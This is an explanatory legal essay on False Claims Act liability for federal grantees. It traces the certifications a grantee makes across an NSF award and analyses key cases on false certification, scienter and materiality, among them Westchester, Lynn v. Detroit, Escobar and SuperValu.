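# False compliance certifications and False Claims Act liability for federal grant recipients

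## What does the False Claims Act punish, and what do grantees certify?

The False Claims Act (FCA) is the federal government's main civil fraud statute. Anyone who knowingly uses a false claim to obtain federal money or property owes the government three times its loss, plus a penalty. Congress passed the Act in 1863, when suppliers were cheating the Union army, and strengthened it substantially in 1986. Hospitals, insurers and drug companies now pay most of the money recovered under it. But the Act also covers federal grants and cooperative agreements, which are similar to grants but give the funding agency a larger part in the work. A grantee, which may be a university, a company, a hospital, a nonprofit or a local government, signs many statements over the life of an award. In some of these, called certifications, it states to the government that it has met, is meeting or will meet a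 condition. If a certification is false and the grantee knew it, the government may be able to sue even after the grantee has spent the money.

### The elements of liability

*Qui Tam* (Doyle, 2021) lists seven kinds of violation under the Act, including conspiracy and concealing a debt to the government. The important ones for grantees are presenting a false claim and making a false record or statement material to a false claim. In either case, a plaintiff has to show a claim on federal money or property, a falsehood, that the falsehood was material, and a guilty state of mind (scienter).

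The U.S. Code (2020) defines a claim broadly as "any request or demand, whether under a contract or otherwise, for money or property". A request to a grantee counts if the money is to advance a government program and the United States supplies any portion of it. So a small laboratory that bills a university for work under the university's federal grant is making a claim, even if the laboratory never contacts the federal government. The definition excludes federal wages, and income subsidies that individuals may spend as they please. Research grants are not excluded, since they go to institutions and come with restrictions on use.

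A claim is plainly false when a grantee bills for work that nobody did. The harder cases involve grantees that did the work but broke some condition along the way. In *Statement for the Record*, Jenny (2026) gave a House committee the Justice Department's account of such cases. Brenna Jenny supervises the department's Civil Fraud Section, which leads its work under the Act. On that account, a grantee can be liable if it certifies in its application that it will follow certain rules and then fails to follow them, or if it makes no false statement in words but omits material information. Lawyers call it express false certification when the grantee states the falsehood, and implied false certification when it claims payment without disclosing a violation. This is a plaintiff's account and takes a broad view of liability, since a promise that a grantee made sincerely and later broke was not obviously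 a false statement when it was made.

The falsehood must also be material. Under the statute, this means that it would naturally tend to affect whether money or property changes hands, or at least could affect it. An undisclosed second grant for the same experiments would very likely meet this test, but a misspelled street name in an application would not. For the rules on disclosing foreign support, Jenny added the practical requirement that the agency confirm that compliance was material for the specific grant under investigation.

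Under the U.S. Code, a plaintiff must prove actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of the truth, but not specific intent to defraud. Negligence, such as carelessly copying the wrong column from a spreadsheet, is not enough. An administrator who hears from two colleagues that the figures look wrong and signs without opening the file is much more exposed to liability.

### One grant from application to closeout

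Suppose a chemist at a private university wants a three-year grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF). The general rules for her grant are in the Uniform Guidance, part 200 of Title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) writes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Uniform Grants Regulation* (2026), the guidance directly binds only federal agencies, and it binds grantees when an agency applies it to them. NSF does so through its award terms. The current version, *Grant General Conditions (GC-1)* (2026), took effect on July 31, 2026 and incorporates part 200 by reference.

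The university signs documents before the chemist starts writing the proposal. It must keep an active registration in SAM.gov, the government's database of award recipients, and review the entry every year until it has filed its last report or received its last payment. In January 2026 the General Services Administration proposed adding certifications about racial discrimination to that registration. This could create obligations across a whole institution and many awards at once, according to the National Law Review's *Federal Certification and Contracting Requirements for Colleges and Universities*.

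The university also needs an indirect cost rate, the percentage it adds to each grant for buildings, administration and other overhead. Under *Required certifications*, section 200.415 of the guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations, someone no lower than a vice president or chief financial officer must sign the certificate for the rate proposal. The university must also certify that it has met the standards on lobbying costs. A lie in this paperwork can do a lot of damage, because an inflated rate raises the bill on every grant that uses it.

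At the application stage, NSF collects one set of certifications from the organization and another from the senior researchers on the project. On an older form for one of NSF's mentoring awards, the *Certification for Authorized Organizational Representative (or Equivalent) or Individual Applicant*, the official who signed certified that the statements in the application were true and agreed to comply with the award terms if NSF made an award. That one signature covered both a statement of present fact and a promise about the future, which raise quite different problems when somebody later alleges fraud.

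Other agencies tie their paperwork to the False Claims Act more openly. HRSA, the federal agency that funds health services for underserved communities, lists the Act among the laws covered by its *Financial Assistance General Certifications and Representations*. The Department of Energy's rules go further. Their *Disclosure Certification Statement*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, has a named person acknowledge that the disclosure "is required to obtain funding from the U.S. Government". That acknowledgment could make it harder for the signer to argue later that the disclosure made no difference.

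In the Justice Department's view, the application can itself be a claim because it asks for money. If the chemist wins the award by lying, which lawyers call fraudulent inducement, the lie can make every later request for payment under the award a false claim, even if the request itself is accurate.

By accepting an NSF award, the university agrees to comply with the applicable federal requirements, and corporate grantees affirm that they have had no federal felony conviction in the past 24 months. Under the current NSF terms, a recipient that accepts an award also certifies that it does not and will not, during the award, operate programs that promote diversity, equity and inclusion "in violation of Federal anti-discrimination laws", or engage in what NSF calls a discriminatory prohibited boycott. In the same clause, NSF describes the anti-discrimination laws as material to the government's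 payment decisions and cites the False Claims Act's definition of "material". Acceptance alone is probably not a claim, because it does not request money, but later claims rest on the statements the recipient makes by accepting.

A university receives grant money by submitting a drawdown request, which is the plainest claim in the whole sequence. Its finance staff enter each request in NSF's online payment system, with detail for every award, and may ask only for what the university currently needs. Many agencies also require periodic financial reports. Under section 200.415, an official who can legally bind the grantee must certify, to the best of that person's knowledge and belief, that the report is "true, complete, and accurate" and that the spending was for the purposes set out in the award. The signer also acknowledges that false information, "or the omission of any material fact",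 may bring criminal, civil or administrative penalties, and the certificate cites the False Claims Act by section number. NSF requires no separate interim or final financial report on awards that it pays through its system, and instead takes the final financial data from the payment requests.

The official who signs that certificate vouches for the accuracy of the report and the purpose of the spending, but does not expressly state that the grantee has obeyed every condition of the award. If the chemist spent all her money on chemistry while her laboratory ignored a data security rule, the official could still sign honestly. A plaintiff would then have to find a false statement in another document or argue that the request for payment implied one.

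If the university passes part of the work to another institution, that institution (a subrecipient) has to certify to the university each time it applies for funds, requests payment or submits a financial report. The same duty applies to every tier of subrecipients. Because of this duty and the statutory definition of a claim, organizations that the funding agency has never dealt with can make false claims under a single grant.

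Grantees are also being asked to justify drawdowns in more detail. According to the University of Maine's *NASA Updates Grant & Cooperative Agreement Terms and Conditions (GCAT)*, NASA now wants a written justification for every payment request, with the amount, the budget category and an explanation of the need. In May 2026 OMB proposed to rewrite the Uniform Guidance as a binding regulation, and Feldesman's *OMB Announces Long-Awaited Substantial Changes to 2 C.F.R. Part 200 (Uniform Guidance)* notes that the draft calls for a brief justification from recipients other than states. Congress has barred OMB from finalizing the rule on or before December 11, 2026, and Legal 500's *Act Now To Participate In OMB's Expedited Consultation On 2 C.F.R. Revisions* (2026) reports that OMB was still consulting tribal governments in November. Each justification would add a statement to the payment request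 that could turn out to be false.

The chemist also files an annual project report no later than 90 days before the end of each budget period. By submitting it, she certifies that its statements are true and complete, and that the text and graphics are the work of the signatories or people they supervise, unless the report indicates otherwise. NSF rightly exempts scientific hypotheses and opinions, because a researcher whose theory later proves wrong has not lied. The certification ends with a warning that cites the False Claims Act. Each lead researcher must also certify once a year that he or she is not a party to a malign foreign talent recruitment program, the legal term for certain foreign schemes to recruit scientists. The same warning follows that certification.

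NSF pays some awards, called continuing grants, in increments. The grantee doesn't need to formally request the next increment. NSF releases it if the program officer has accepted the annual progress report, the science is progressing satisfactorily and the funds are available. The report therefore functions much like a request for money, although it isn't one on its face. A plaintiff might plead a false report as a claim or, more cautiously, as a false record material to a claim.

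The university must also tell NSF within 30 days if it discovers that the chemist left current outside support out of her application. Crowell & Moring's *OMB Final Rule Rewrites the Uniform Guidance* describes a broader duty for applicants and recipients to promptly disclose in writing any credible evidence of a False Claims Act violation in connection with the award. They must disclose it to both the agency and its inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, even if the evidence could support a case against them.

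Closeout begins when the award ends. The university then has 120 days to submit its last payment request, which is a claim like the earlier ones. The chemist has the same 120 days to submit her final project report, which indicates that the work is complete. If the university promised to share the costs, an authorized official certifies how much it contributed. Once NSF has paid the last request, it has nothing further to pay, but the university must keep its financial records for three more years.

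### A breach is not yet a fraud

A grantee can break the terms of an award without defrauding anybody. Suppose a university's accountants apply last year's indirect cost rate by mistake and charge NSF too much. NSF will disallow the excess, meaning it will refuse to pay it, and it can do so whether the accountants were dishonest, careless or confused. But if the finance director knows the rate is out of date and sends the same request anyway because the department is short of money, the request is a knowingly false claim.

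An agency can remedy a plain breach without going to court. The mildest remedy is delay, as when NSF holds up new funding and extensions because reports are late. NSF can also disallow costs, recover money it has already paid, and suspend payments to a grantee that fails to report income from its project. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Certifications and representations* (2024) allows agencies to require certifications every year, and more often from a recipient that has failed to meet a requirement. These certifications add to the statements that could be used in a later fraud case.

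Termination is the heavier remedy. NSF normally tells the grantee what is wrong and gives it a chance to fix the problem, but it can terminate without notice to protect the government's interests. The grantee then has 30 days to request a review, and the termination stays in force in the meantime. NSF can also terminate an award that no longer serves the agency's priorities, even if the grantee has not breached its terms. That power is fairly new. The Congressional Research Service notes that under the original 2013 guidance, an agency could terminate on its own initiative only when the grantee had failed to comply. Serious violations can lead to debarment, which temporarily excludes the grantee from awards across the federal government.

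Most of these remedies weaken as the agency pays out the grant. NSF cannot withhold a payment it has already made, and terminating a finished project achieves very little. Disallowance still works afterward, but it recovers only the disallowed cost. Debarment deters only grantees who expect to want federal money again. The False Claims Act works even when the agency has nothing left that the grantee wants, and its damages exceed the loss, but the government has to prove much more than a breach.

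### Where the cases come from

Whistleblowers bring the most cases. They are private people, often insiders and increasingly analysts of public data, who file suits on the government's behalf, called qui tam suits, for a share of the recovery. Agencies refer other cases after their inspectors general or auditors find something odd in an award. The Justice Department develops the rest itself from data analysis or leads in related investigations. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, whistleblowers filed 1,297 suits and the government opened 401 investigations, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*.

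The settlements and judgments in that announcement total more than $6.8 billion, the most for any year in the Act's history. Not all of that money has been collected. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the total includes large judgments still on appeal, among them $1.6 billion against the drug company Janssen.

The Justice Department pursues grantees, but grants account for very little of the money it recovered under the False Claims Act in fiscal year 2025. More than $5.7 billion came from health care. Matters involving the Defense Department brought in over $600 million more, according to Covington's *Justice Department Announces Record Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). That leaves roughly half a billion dollars for everything else, including customs fraud, pandemic loans and all grants. The larger of the two research-grant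 settlements that Jenny described to Congress was for $15 million, or about 0.2 percent of the year's total.

A compute award is an allocation of computing time that the government provides instead of money or alongside it. Once the recipient has used the time, the agency can no longer withhold it or take it back. If the government attaches conditions to computing time for AI developers, it will need a way to enforce them afterward, and one option would be to sue over a false certification.

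## When does a broken promise count as a false statement?

A plaintiff can argue in several ways that a grantee that broke a condition also made a false statement to the government. Suppose a grant requires a university to encrypt patient data, and the university has never encrypted any. The plaintiff could point to a signed form stating that it does (express certification), a payment request that didn't disclose the violation (implied certification), or a promise in the application that the university never planned to keep (fraudulent inducement, also called promissory fraud when the lie is a promise).

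Nobody disputes that an express falsehood can create liability, but courts disagreed for years about implied ones. According to Mondaq's *Escobar At Ten*, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, rejected implied certification entirely. The Second and Sixth Circuits accepted it only where the government had expressly made compliance a condition of payment, while the First, Fourth and D.C. Circuits did not require an express condition. In 2016 the Supreme Court upheld the theory in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar*, at least for claims that describe what the claimant provided and are misleading because they omit a violation. The decision shifted much of the dispute to materiality, but left open whether a bare request for money implies anything. That question matters for grants because a drawdown request may contain little more than an award number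 and an amount.

### Past, present and future

Fraud traditionally requires a misstatement about a past or existing fact. The law treats a promise about the future as a matter of contract, as Crowell & Moring's *Future Promises of Compliance with Federal Laws Cannot Form the Basis* (2024) explains. A case can therefore depend on whether the recipient certified past or present compliance or promised to comply in the future.

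A broken promise counts as a false statement only if the university didn't intend to keep it when the official signed. If the university writes "we will encrypt all patient data", the only existing fact it conveys is that it intends to do so. To prove that statement false, a plaintiff has to prove what somebody was planning on the day of signature. This is much harder than disproving "we have encrypted all patient data since January" or "we encrypt all patient data", which the plaintiff can compare with the server logs. However, "we encrypt all patient data" covers only the day of signature. If the university switches the encryption off a month later, the old statement doesn't become false, and the plaintiff needs a newer one.

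Some agencies now write certifications in more than one tense, as the National Science Foundation does in its clause on diversity programs. Many older certifications contain only promises, and two courts have treated such promises very differently.

### Westchester County

Between April 2000 and April 2006, Westchester County, New York, obtained more than $52 million in housing and community development money from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). Congress allows HUD to make the main grant only if the recipient certifies that it will "affirmatively further fair housing". The county signed that certification every year, seven times in all. Each time it stated that it would analyze the impediments to fair housing choice in its area, take appropriate action to overcome them, and keep records of both.

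Fair housing differs from affordable housing. A county that builds cheap apartments makes housing more affordable, but if it builds them all where most Black residents already live, it may leave segregation unchanged or worsen it. Westchester's two written analyses, from 2000 and 2004, dealt almost entirely with affordability. The first listed ten obstacles, including the price of land, slow project reviews and local opposition, and the second listed thirteen. Neither included racial discrimination or segregation.

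The county had plenty of warning. In 1996, HUD advised it to describe the degree of segregation by race. An outline in the county's files ended with a reminder that the plan was "not a report on affordable housing, but FAIR HOUSING!!!"

The Anti-Discrimination Center of Metro New York, a nonprofit group, filed a qui tam suit in 2006. The center was an outsider, but the county had included both analyses in plans it submitted to HUD. The official who ran the grants also testified that she had told the center the county saw discrimination in terms of income rather than race. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, nobody had litigated a fair housing case through the False Claims Act before. The Justice Department at first declined to intervene, and the center pursued the case alone after the court unsealed the complaint in January 2007.

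Two years later Judge Cote (2009), in *United States of America (ex rel), et al v. Westchester County*, ruled without a trial that the certifications were false. The county argued that it had considered race by reviewing census data and discrimination complaints, and that income was a fair proxy for race. Cote found no record of any analysis connecting that material to barriers based on race. She reasoned that more affordable housing might do little about segregation unless the county at least examined where the housing went.

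Cote's ruling was narrow. It rested on the county's failure to produce either the analysis it had promised or a record of it. She did not require the county to find discrimination where none existed, or to adopt any particular policy against it. The parties had argued at length over whether the county should have pressed reluctant towns harder, but she thought neither side's evidence on that point settled whether the certifications were false. The case shows other plaintiffs that it is far easier to prove that a document doesn't exist than that a housing policy was inadequate.

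The county also sent HUD about 25 payment vouchers a month, or roughly 1,800 over the six years. Cote held that each voucher impliedly certified compliance. The county objected that its certification was prospective and so governed eligibility for the program, not payment. She answered that for a grant, eligibility and payment are "in a sense the same". Second Circuit law, which bound her, still required an express condition of payment in 2009. She found one in the housing statute and its regulations.

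Cote's handling of the seven express certifications is less convincing. The county had written that it "will conduct" an analysis, yet she found the certifications false regardless of whether the officials meant it when they signed. In a footnote, she treated the certification as a statement that an analysis existed. That reading is easier to defend for the later years than for the first, since by then the county was renewing its promise after filing an analysis that ignored race.

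Cote left it to a jury to decide whether the county had acted knowingly, but no jury heard the case. On August 10, 2009, she approved a settlement that Relman Colfax, the law firm that represented the center, values at $62.5 million. The Justice Department (2009) filed its own complaint against the county the same day.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order of Settlement and Dismissal* required the county to pay $30 million over the False Claims Act allegations. Only $8.4 million of this went directly to the United States. The other $21.6 million went into the county's own account at HUD to pay for new affordable housing in Westchester. The county also had to spend another $30 million of its own money on housing and pay $2.5 million toward the center's legal fees and costs. It had seven years to ensure that at least 750 affordable homes were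 developed, including at least 630 in municipalities where fewer than 3 percent of residents were Black and fewer than 7 percent were Hispanic. A court-appointed monitor could inspect the county's records. The county denied all the allegations and admitted no liability.

The housing obligations came from claims under the housing statute, not the False Claims Act. The government added these claims when it intervened, which allowed it to seek orders as well as money, and the county accepted the building program to settle them. In a later case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, *County of Westchester v. United States Department of Housing and Urban Development*, HUD and its fellow defendants argued that the county had breached the settlement too.

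### Detroit

Detroit won a case about very similar wording. The city receives money from the Federal Transit Administration (FTA) and gave the agency "certifications and assurances" every year. In 2017 Gregory Lynn and Paulette Hamilton filed a qui tam suit over them. They alleged, among other things, that performance reports on the city's paratransit service, which carries disabled riders, used a 40-minute pickup window although the FTA required a 30-minute one. A contractor had prepared the reports. Lynn and Hamilton argued that the city was breaking the FTA's rules and that its annual certifications of compliance were therefore fraudulent.

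Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) summarizes *United States ex rel. Lynn v. City of Detroit*. The trial court ruled for the city in September 2024, and the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Michigan, affirmed on April 10, 2026. In its paperwork the city "agrees to comply with all federal laws, regulations, and requirements". The judges read this as a promise of future compliance, which cannot support a fraud claim. If Detroit broke the promise, the FTA could treat that as a breach of the grant terms, but the city had not misstated a fact by making it.

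The relators tried to save the claim by arguing promissory fraud, meaning that the city had never intended to keep its promise. The Sixth Circuit refused to consider the theory because the relators hadn't pleaded it, and noted that it had never endorsed promissory fraud in a False Claims Act case. The theory would probably have failed anyway, because the trial court, as Crowell & Moring reports, found no evidence that the officials who signed had no intention of complying.

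The city's certifications gained some present-tense language in 2019, but this did not help the relators because the noncompliance they alleged came earlier. A plaintiff has to match each violation to the words the grantee had signed by that time, so an agency that later improves its form cannot use the new wording against old conduct. Anyone drafting conditions for government computing time would have to get the tense right before the first award.

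The *Lynn* decision leaves more room for plaintiffs than its main holding suggests, because the relators pleaded their case badly. Their final complaint was nearly 700 pages long with exhibits but contained only one count. In January 2023 they asked to add five more counts, including claims based on implied certification and on false records. A judge refused, citing undue delay and repeated failures to fix the complaint, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion & Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Relief from Judgment* (2025). The trial court therefore never decided whether Detroit's requests for money implied compliance, as Westchester's had.

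The false-records claim might have been the strongest. A report on last month's van punctuality describes the past, so the city could not have defended it as a promise. The relators would still have had to show that the reports were false and that the ten-minute difference was material. An earlier version of their complaint had cited the old false-records provision, but their lawyer removed it, and they later told the court that they had not authorized the change.

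The two cases are hard to reconcile on express certifications. Cote found that a promise to conduct an analysis was false because the county had not conducted one, while the Sixth Circuit held that a promise to obey the law was not a statement of fact. Westchester's promise was more specific, and the county kept renewing it after the failure had begun, but neither difference makes a promise about future conduct a statement about past conduct. The Sixth Circuit's reasoning is closer to the ordinary law of fraud, but it does not bind courts in New York or affect Cote's finding about the payment requests.

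### Promises that were lies when made

The Sixth Circuit has never endorsed this theory, but other appeals courts accept it. Two of the leading cases concern federal student aid. Participating colleges must agree not to pay recruiters per student enrolled, because such payments tempt recruiters to sign up people unlikely to benefit.

In *United States ex rel. Main v. Oakland City University* (2005), a former admissions director alleged that an Indiana university had promised to follow this rule while planning to break it. The trial judge dismissed the suit because the university had made its promise in an application for eligibility, which did not itself ask for money. The Seventh Circuit revived it. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that failing to keep a promise is only a breach of contract unless the party made the promise intending to break it, which is fraud. The later payments could support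 liability if the lie was an essential step toward them, even though the government used one form for the promise and another for the money.

Easterbrook also limited the theory. A university that makes a mistake in following a complicated regulation has not made a knowingly false statement. Taking federal money and then violating a condition is only a breach unless the university lied. Before 2016, the Seventh Circuit could therefore accept liability for insincere promises, which depends on a lie at the start, and still reject implied certification, which depends on the grantee's silence when it asks for payment.

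The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, went further a year later in *United States ex rel. Hendow v. University of Phoenix*. Two former enrollment counselors alleged that the university paid recruiters according to the number of students they enrolled and concealed this from the Department of Education. They said it kept two sets of personnel files, one with the real reviews and one with reviews to show government inspectors. The court allowed the suit to proceed on both false certification and promissory fraud. It also rejected the argument that the promise concerned only participation in the program and not payment, which Cote later compared to Westchester's argument.

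Both appeals came before trial, when judges assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so neither court found that a university had lied. Proving a lie would have required evidence of intent, and a duplicate set of files is about the strongest such evidence. More often, a plaintiff will have to use budgets, emails and meeting notes to argue that a grantee cannot have meant its promise to follow a rule it was already breaking and had no plan to stop breaking.

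It can be hard to decide whether a promise was false when the person who signed it is not the person who must carry it out. At a large university, a vice president may sign a promise in good faith while a laboratory director has already decided to ignore it. In the Detroit case, the trial court looked for dishonest intent among the officials who signed and found none. This reasoning gives grantees only limited protection, because the Act also covers deliberate ignorance, and a signer who deliberately avoids hearing from the laboratory may be liable.

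A plaintiff has an easier case when the recipient renews its promise. Suppose our university sincerely promises in January 2025 to encrypt its patient data, then runs short of money in June and abandons the project. The promise was honest when made, so the university has only breached the grant. In January 2026, an official who knows this signs the same promise again, with no plan to restart the work. This time the official is knowingly making a false statement. For money the university drew between June 2025 and January 2026, a plaintiff would have to rely on implied certification or find another document in which the university misdescribed its security.

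### What the grantee believed

A false statement leads to liability only if the grantee made it knowingly. Knowledge is simple enough to judge when the condition is clear, but grant conditions often use words like "appropriate", "reasonable" and "adequate". Before 2023, some courts let defendants escape liability if their conduct fit any objectively reasonable reading of an unclear rule, even one their lawyers thought of years later.

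The Supreme Court ended that defense in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023). The relators alleged that supermarket pharmacies had widely discounted their prices but reported their higher list prices to government health programs as "usual and customary." The Court held that knowledge under the Act depends on what the defendant actually believed. It gave the example of a road sign that tells motorists to drive only at reasonable speeds. A driver who knows nothing else may not know the limit. But if a police officer told him that morning that anything over 50 miles an hour is unreasonable, and the cars around him are all doing 48, he can't claim the sign confused him.

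A 2026 drug-pricing case, *United States ex rel. Sheldon v. Allergan Sales*, illustrates the kind of evidence that can now keep a suit alive. Drug manufacturers must report the best price they give private buyers, because Medicaid uses it to calculate the rebates they owe. The relator alleged that Forest Laboratories gave several discounts on the same drug without adding them together, so it reported too high a price and paid too little in rebates. The trial court dismissed the case, concluding that these facts could not amount to knowledge. As Gibson Dunn recounts, the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for Maryland, Virginia and nearby states, reversed. Forest had asked the federal Medicaid agency in writing to change a rule's language so that companies would not have to combine discounts. The agency declined and, according to the relator, issued guidance emphasizing that companies did have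 to combine them. The judges thought this supported an inference that Forest knew its reported prices might well be false, or recklessly disregarded that risk.

The company has not lost the case, and it may still persuade a jury that it believed its own reading. However, the decision complicates the usual advice to ask the agency when a condition is unclear. Asking helps an honest grantee, and full disclosure to the government can be evidence that a defendant did not act knowingly, as Cote noted in the Westchester case. But if a grantee asks, receives an unwelcome answer and carries on as before, the plaintiff can use that exchange as strong evidence that the grantee acted knowingly.

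Suppose a condition is truly ambiguous, but the grantee believed it was violating the condition. For example, a grant requires "reasonable steps" to protect research data. The university's head of security emails the vice president that their steps are not reasonable by any standard he knows, and she certifies compliance anyway. Three years later, the university's lawyers find a respectable reading of the condition under which those steps complied. Under *SuperValu*, her knowledge depends on what she believed when she signed, so a jury could still find that she acted knowingly.

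The lawyers' work still matters, though, because the plaintiff must also prove that the certification was false. That depends on what the condition meant, regardless of what the vice president believed. If the judge adopts the lenient reading, the university complied and her certification was true, so the Act does not punish it even though she thought she was lying. Ambiguity can therefore protect a grantee that believed it was violating a condition, but only if the court adopts a reading under which the grantee complied.

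A grantee that sincerely misread the condition, by contrast, made a false certification but did not do so knowingly, even if the mistake was careless. It still has to convince a jury that it was sincere, which is difficult if its reading was far-fetched. Eli Lilly, the drug company, asked the Supreme Court to decide whether an "objectively unreasonable" interpretation can count as "highly probative" evidence of guilty knowledge. The Court declined the case on May 18, 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. ex rel. Streck v. Eli Lilly & Co* (2026). For now, a plaintiff can still argue that a reading was so strained that the defendant cannot have believed it.

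## Who decides that a condition mattered?

Suppose the university certified that it had encrypted its patient data, knowing that it never had. It isn't liable under the False Claims Act unless the falsehood was material to the government's decision to pay. Judges and juries decide whether it was. The agency that wrote the encryption rule will usually say that the rule mattered, and since 2025 the government has also asked many grantees to agree, as a term of the award, that certain conditions matter. But the Supreme Court has told judges and juries to look at how the government reacts to violations as well as how it describes its rules.

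### The *Escobar* test

*Universal Health Services v. Escobar*, the 2016 decision that upheld implied certification, also set the modern test for materiality. Lathrop GPM's *U.S. Supreme Court Clarifies Basis for Liability Under the False Claims Act* recounts the case of Yarushka Rivera, a teenager on Massachusetts Medicaid who received counseling at a clinic owned by a subsidiary of Universal Health Services. She reacted badly to a drug the clinic prescribed for bipolar disorder and died of a seizure in 2009. Her parents then learned that only one of the five professionals who had treated her was properly licensed. Another, whom the clinic had presented as a psychiatrist, was a nurse with no authority to prescribe drugs unsupervised. The clinic billed Medicaid using codes for particular kinds of therapy and staff, and did not disclose the missing licenses.

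In *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar*, the company argued that it could be liable only for violating a rule that the government had expressly made a condition of payment. The Justice Department argued that a rule was material whenever a violation would entitle the government to refuse payment. All eight justices rejected both positions. According to SCOTUSblog, the Court held that liability for hiding a violation does not depend on whether the government expressly designated the rule as a condition of payment.

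Justice Clarence Thomas, who wrote the opinion, argued that a rule can be material without a label. If the government orders guns without specifying that they must shoot, the supplier still knows that guns that don't shoot are worthless to the buyer. He also argued that a label isn't enough. Suppose the government buys health services and requires the provider to use American-made staplers. Under the Justice Department's theory, a clinic that bills for good medical care while using foreign staplers commits fraud, even if the government routinely pays clinics that it knows are doing this. Thomas added that if the government made contractors swear to obey the entire U.S. Code, the same theory would make every undisclosed violation material.

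The label "condition of payment" is still relevant evidence. It tells a grantee something about the agency's priorities if the agency applies it to two conditions out of two hundred, but very little if the agency applies it to all of them.

Courts also look at how the agency responds to violations it discovers. If it consistently refuses to pay claims that break the rule, and the defendant knows this, the rule is probably material. If it pays a particular claim in full despite actually knowing about the violation, that is "very strong evidence" against materiality, as Manatt's *False Claims Act* explains. Regularly paying that type of claim despite such knowledge is also strong evidence against materiality, though slightly weaker. Minor or insubstantial violations aren't material. The Court called the standard "demanding", and Akin Gump's *Summary and Significance of the Supreme Court's Decision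 in Escobar* (2016) quotes its warning that the Act is not a means of punishing "garden-variety breaches of contract or regulatory violations".

The justices sent the case back to the First Circuit, which ruled for Rivera's parents later in 2016 because licensing and supervision were central to what Medicaid thought it was buying. The company pointed out that Medicaid had kept paying the clinic. But officials can hear an accusation without knowing whether it is true, and the judges found no evidence that Medicaid officials had actually known of the violations when they paid.

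### When the government knows and keeps paying

In *United States ex rel. Harman v. Trinity Industries* (2017), the relator, Joshua Harman, lost a judgment of about $663 million because the government had kept paying. Trinity made end units for highway guardrails, which states bought with federal funding. It changed the design in 2005 without telling the Federal Highway Administration. Harman, a competitor, argued that Trinity was falsely certifying its guardrails as the approved product, and a jury agreed. But the agency had heard Harman's allegations before the trial and responded with a memorandum saying the units were eligible for federal reimbursement, and it kept reimbursing the states. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that on this record no reasonable jury could have found the change material.

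The relator, Thomas Prose, won his appeal in *United States v. Molina Healthcare of Illinois* (2021). Illinois paid Molina, a Medicaid insurer, a fixed monthly amount for each patient, and much more for patients in nursing homes. Prose's company provided specialized care to those patients until its contract with Molina ended. He alleged that Molina never replaced the service but kept collecting the higher rate. Molina responded that the state had kept paying after it found out. The Seventh Circuit let the suit proceed anyway, reasoning that the state could have had many reasons to keep paying, such as needing time to fix the problem without harming patients who had nothing to do with it.

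The two decisions are easier to reconcile than they look. In Trinity, the court had a full trial record and a written statement from the highway agency that it would keep paying. In Prose, the relator only had to make plausible allegations at the pleading stage, and Molina might still have been able to prove later that Illinois didn't care. The cases also differed in what the government received. Molina was allegedly charging for care that nobody provided, and it is hard to imagine a more material fact, whereas the highway agency had decided that it was still getting an acceptable guardrail.

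For a grantee, the agency's reaction to a violation can matter more than the wording of the award. Suppose a program officer at the National Science Foundation learns that a university has not encrypted its data, writes back "please fix this when you can", and releases the next increment of the grant. The university's lawyers will show that email to the jury. If the officer had instead frozen the money until the university encrypted its data, the email chain would be excellent evidence for the government. Under *Molina*, a court can consider any good reasons the officer may have had to keep paying, such as not wanting to end a clinical trial halfway through, but the government is safer if the officer writes them down at the time.

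If the agency discovers the violation only after the grant has ended, it has no payment left to refuse, so the plaintiff cannot cite a refusal as evidence that the condition mattered. This doesn't count against the government, because the agency paid without knowing of the violation. But the plaintiff has to find other evidence, most obviously how the agency treated other grantees that broke the same rule.

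Mark Pannek, a former employee of the food and biofuel company Archer Daniels Midland, alleged that the company had obtained federal grants and contracts by making false statements about its cybersecurity. On September 2, 2026, Judge Sunil Harjani of the federal district court in Chicago dismissed the complaint. According to Mondaq's *In A First, District Court Dismisses FCA Cybersecurity Complaint* (2026), Harjani found that Pannek had described three false statements in enough detail but had not adequately explained why they mattered. Pannek had relied on the government's general interest in cybersecurity, settlements with other companies, and the fact that compliance was a condition of payment. Citing *Escobar*, Harjani held that the condition-of-payment label was not enough. He wanted specific facts showing that the government cared about this company's cybersecurity when it decided to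 fund it.

That rule is hard for a relator to meet, because relators rarely have access to an agency's internal discussions. The Justice Department can ask the agency, but the agency's view counts for less if it was formed only after the department decided to sue.

### Asking grantees to agree in advance

An agency might try to avoid this inquiry by having the grantee sign a statement that the condition is material. President Trump tried this in Executive Order 14173, signed on January 21, 2025. The order, which Chief Judge Diaz (2026) quotes in *National Association of Diversity Officers in Higher Education v. Trump*, requires agencies to include in every grant and contract a term in which the recipient agrees that obeying federal discrimination law "in all respects" is material under the False Claims Act. The recipient must also certify that it runs no programs promoting diversity, equity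 and inclusion (DEI) that violate those laws.

The certification gives the government a statement that may turn out to be false, and the agreement about materiality is meant to help prove that the falsehood mattered. The agreement covers an entire body of law, so it resembles Thomas's example of a contractor swearing to obey the whole U.S. Code. The resemblance isn't perfect, since a ban on racial discrimination matters far more than a rule about staplers. But discrimination law includes minor violations as well as serious ones, and the order's wording does not distinguish between them.

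In May 2025 Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, launched the Civil Rights Fraud Initiative to bring cases on this basis. Mondaq's *What Nonprofits Receiving Federal Funds Need To Know* quotes the founding memorandum, which targets recipients that knowingly use racial preferences, including DEI programs that "assign benefits or burdens on race, ethnicity, or national origin". The memorandum also warned universities that they could violate the Act by encouraging antisemitism, refusing to protect Jewish students, or adopting certain policies on bathrooms and women's sports. That month the Justice Department reportedly told Harvard it was investigating the university's admissions under the Act.

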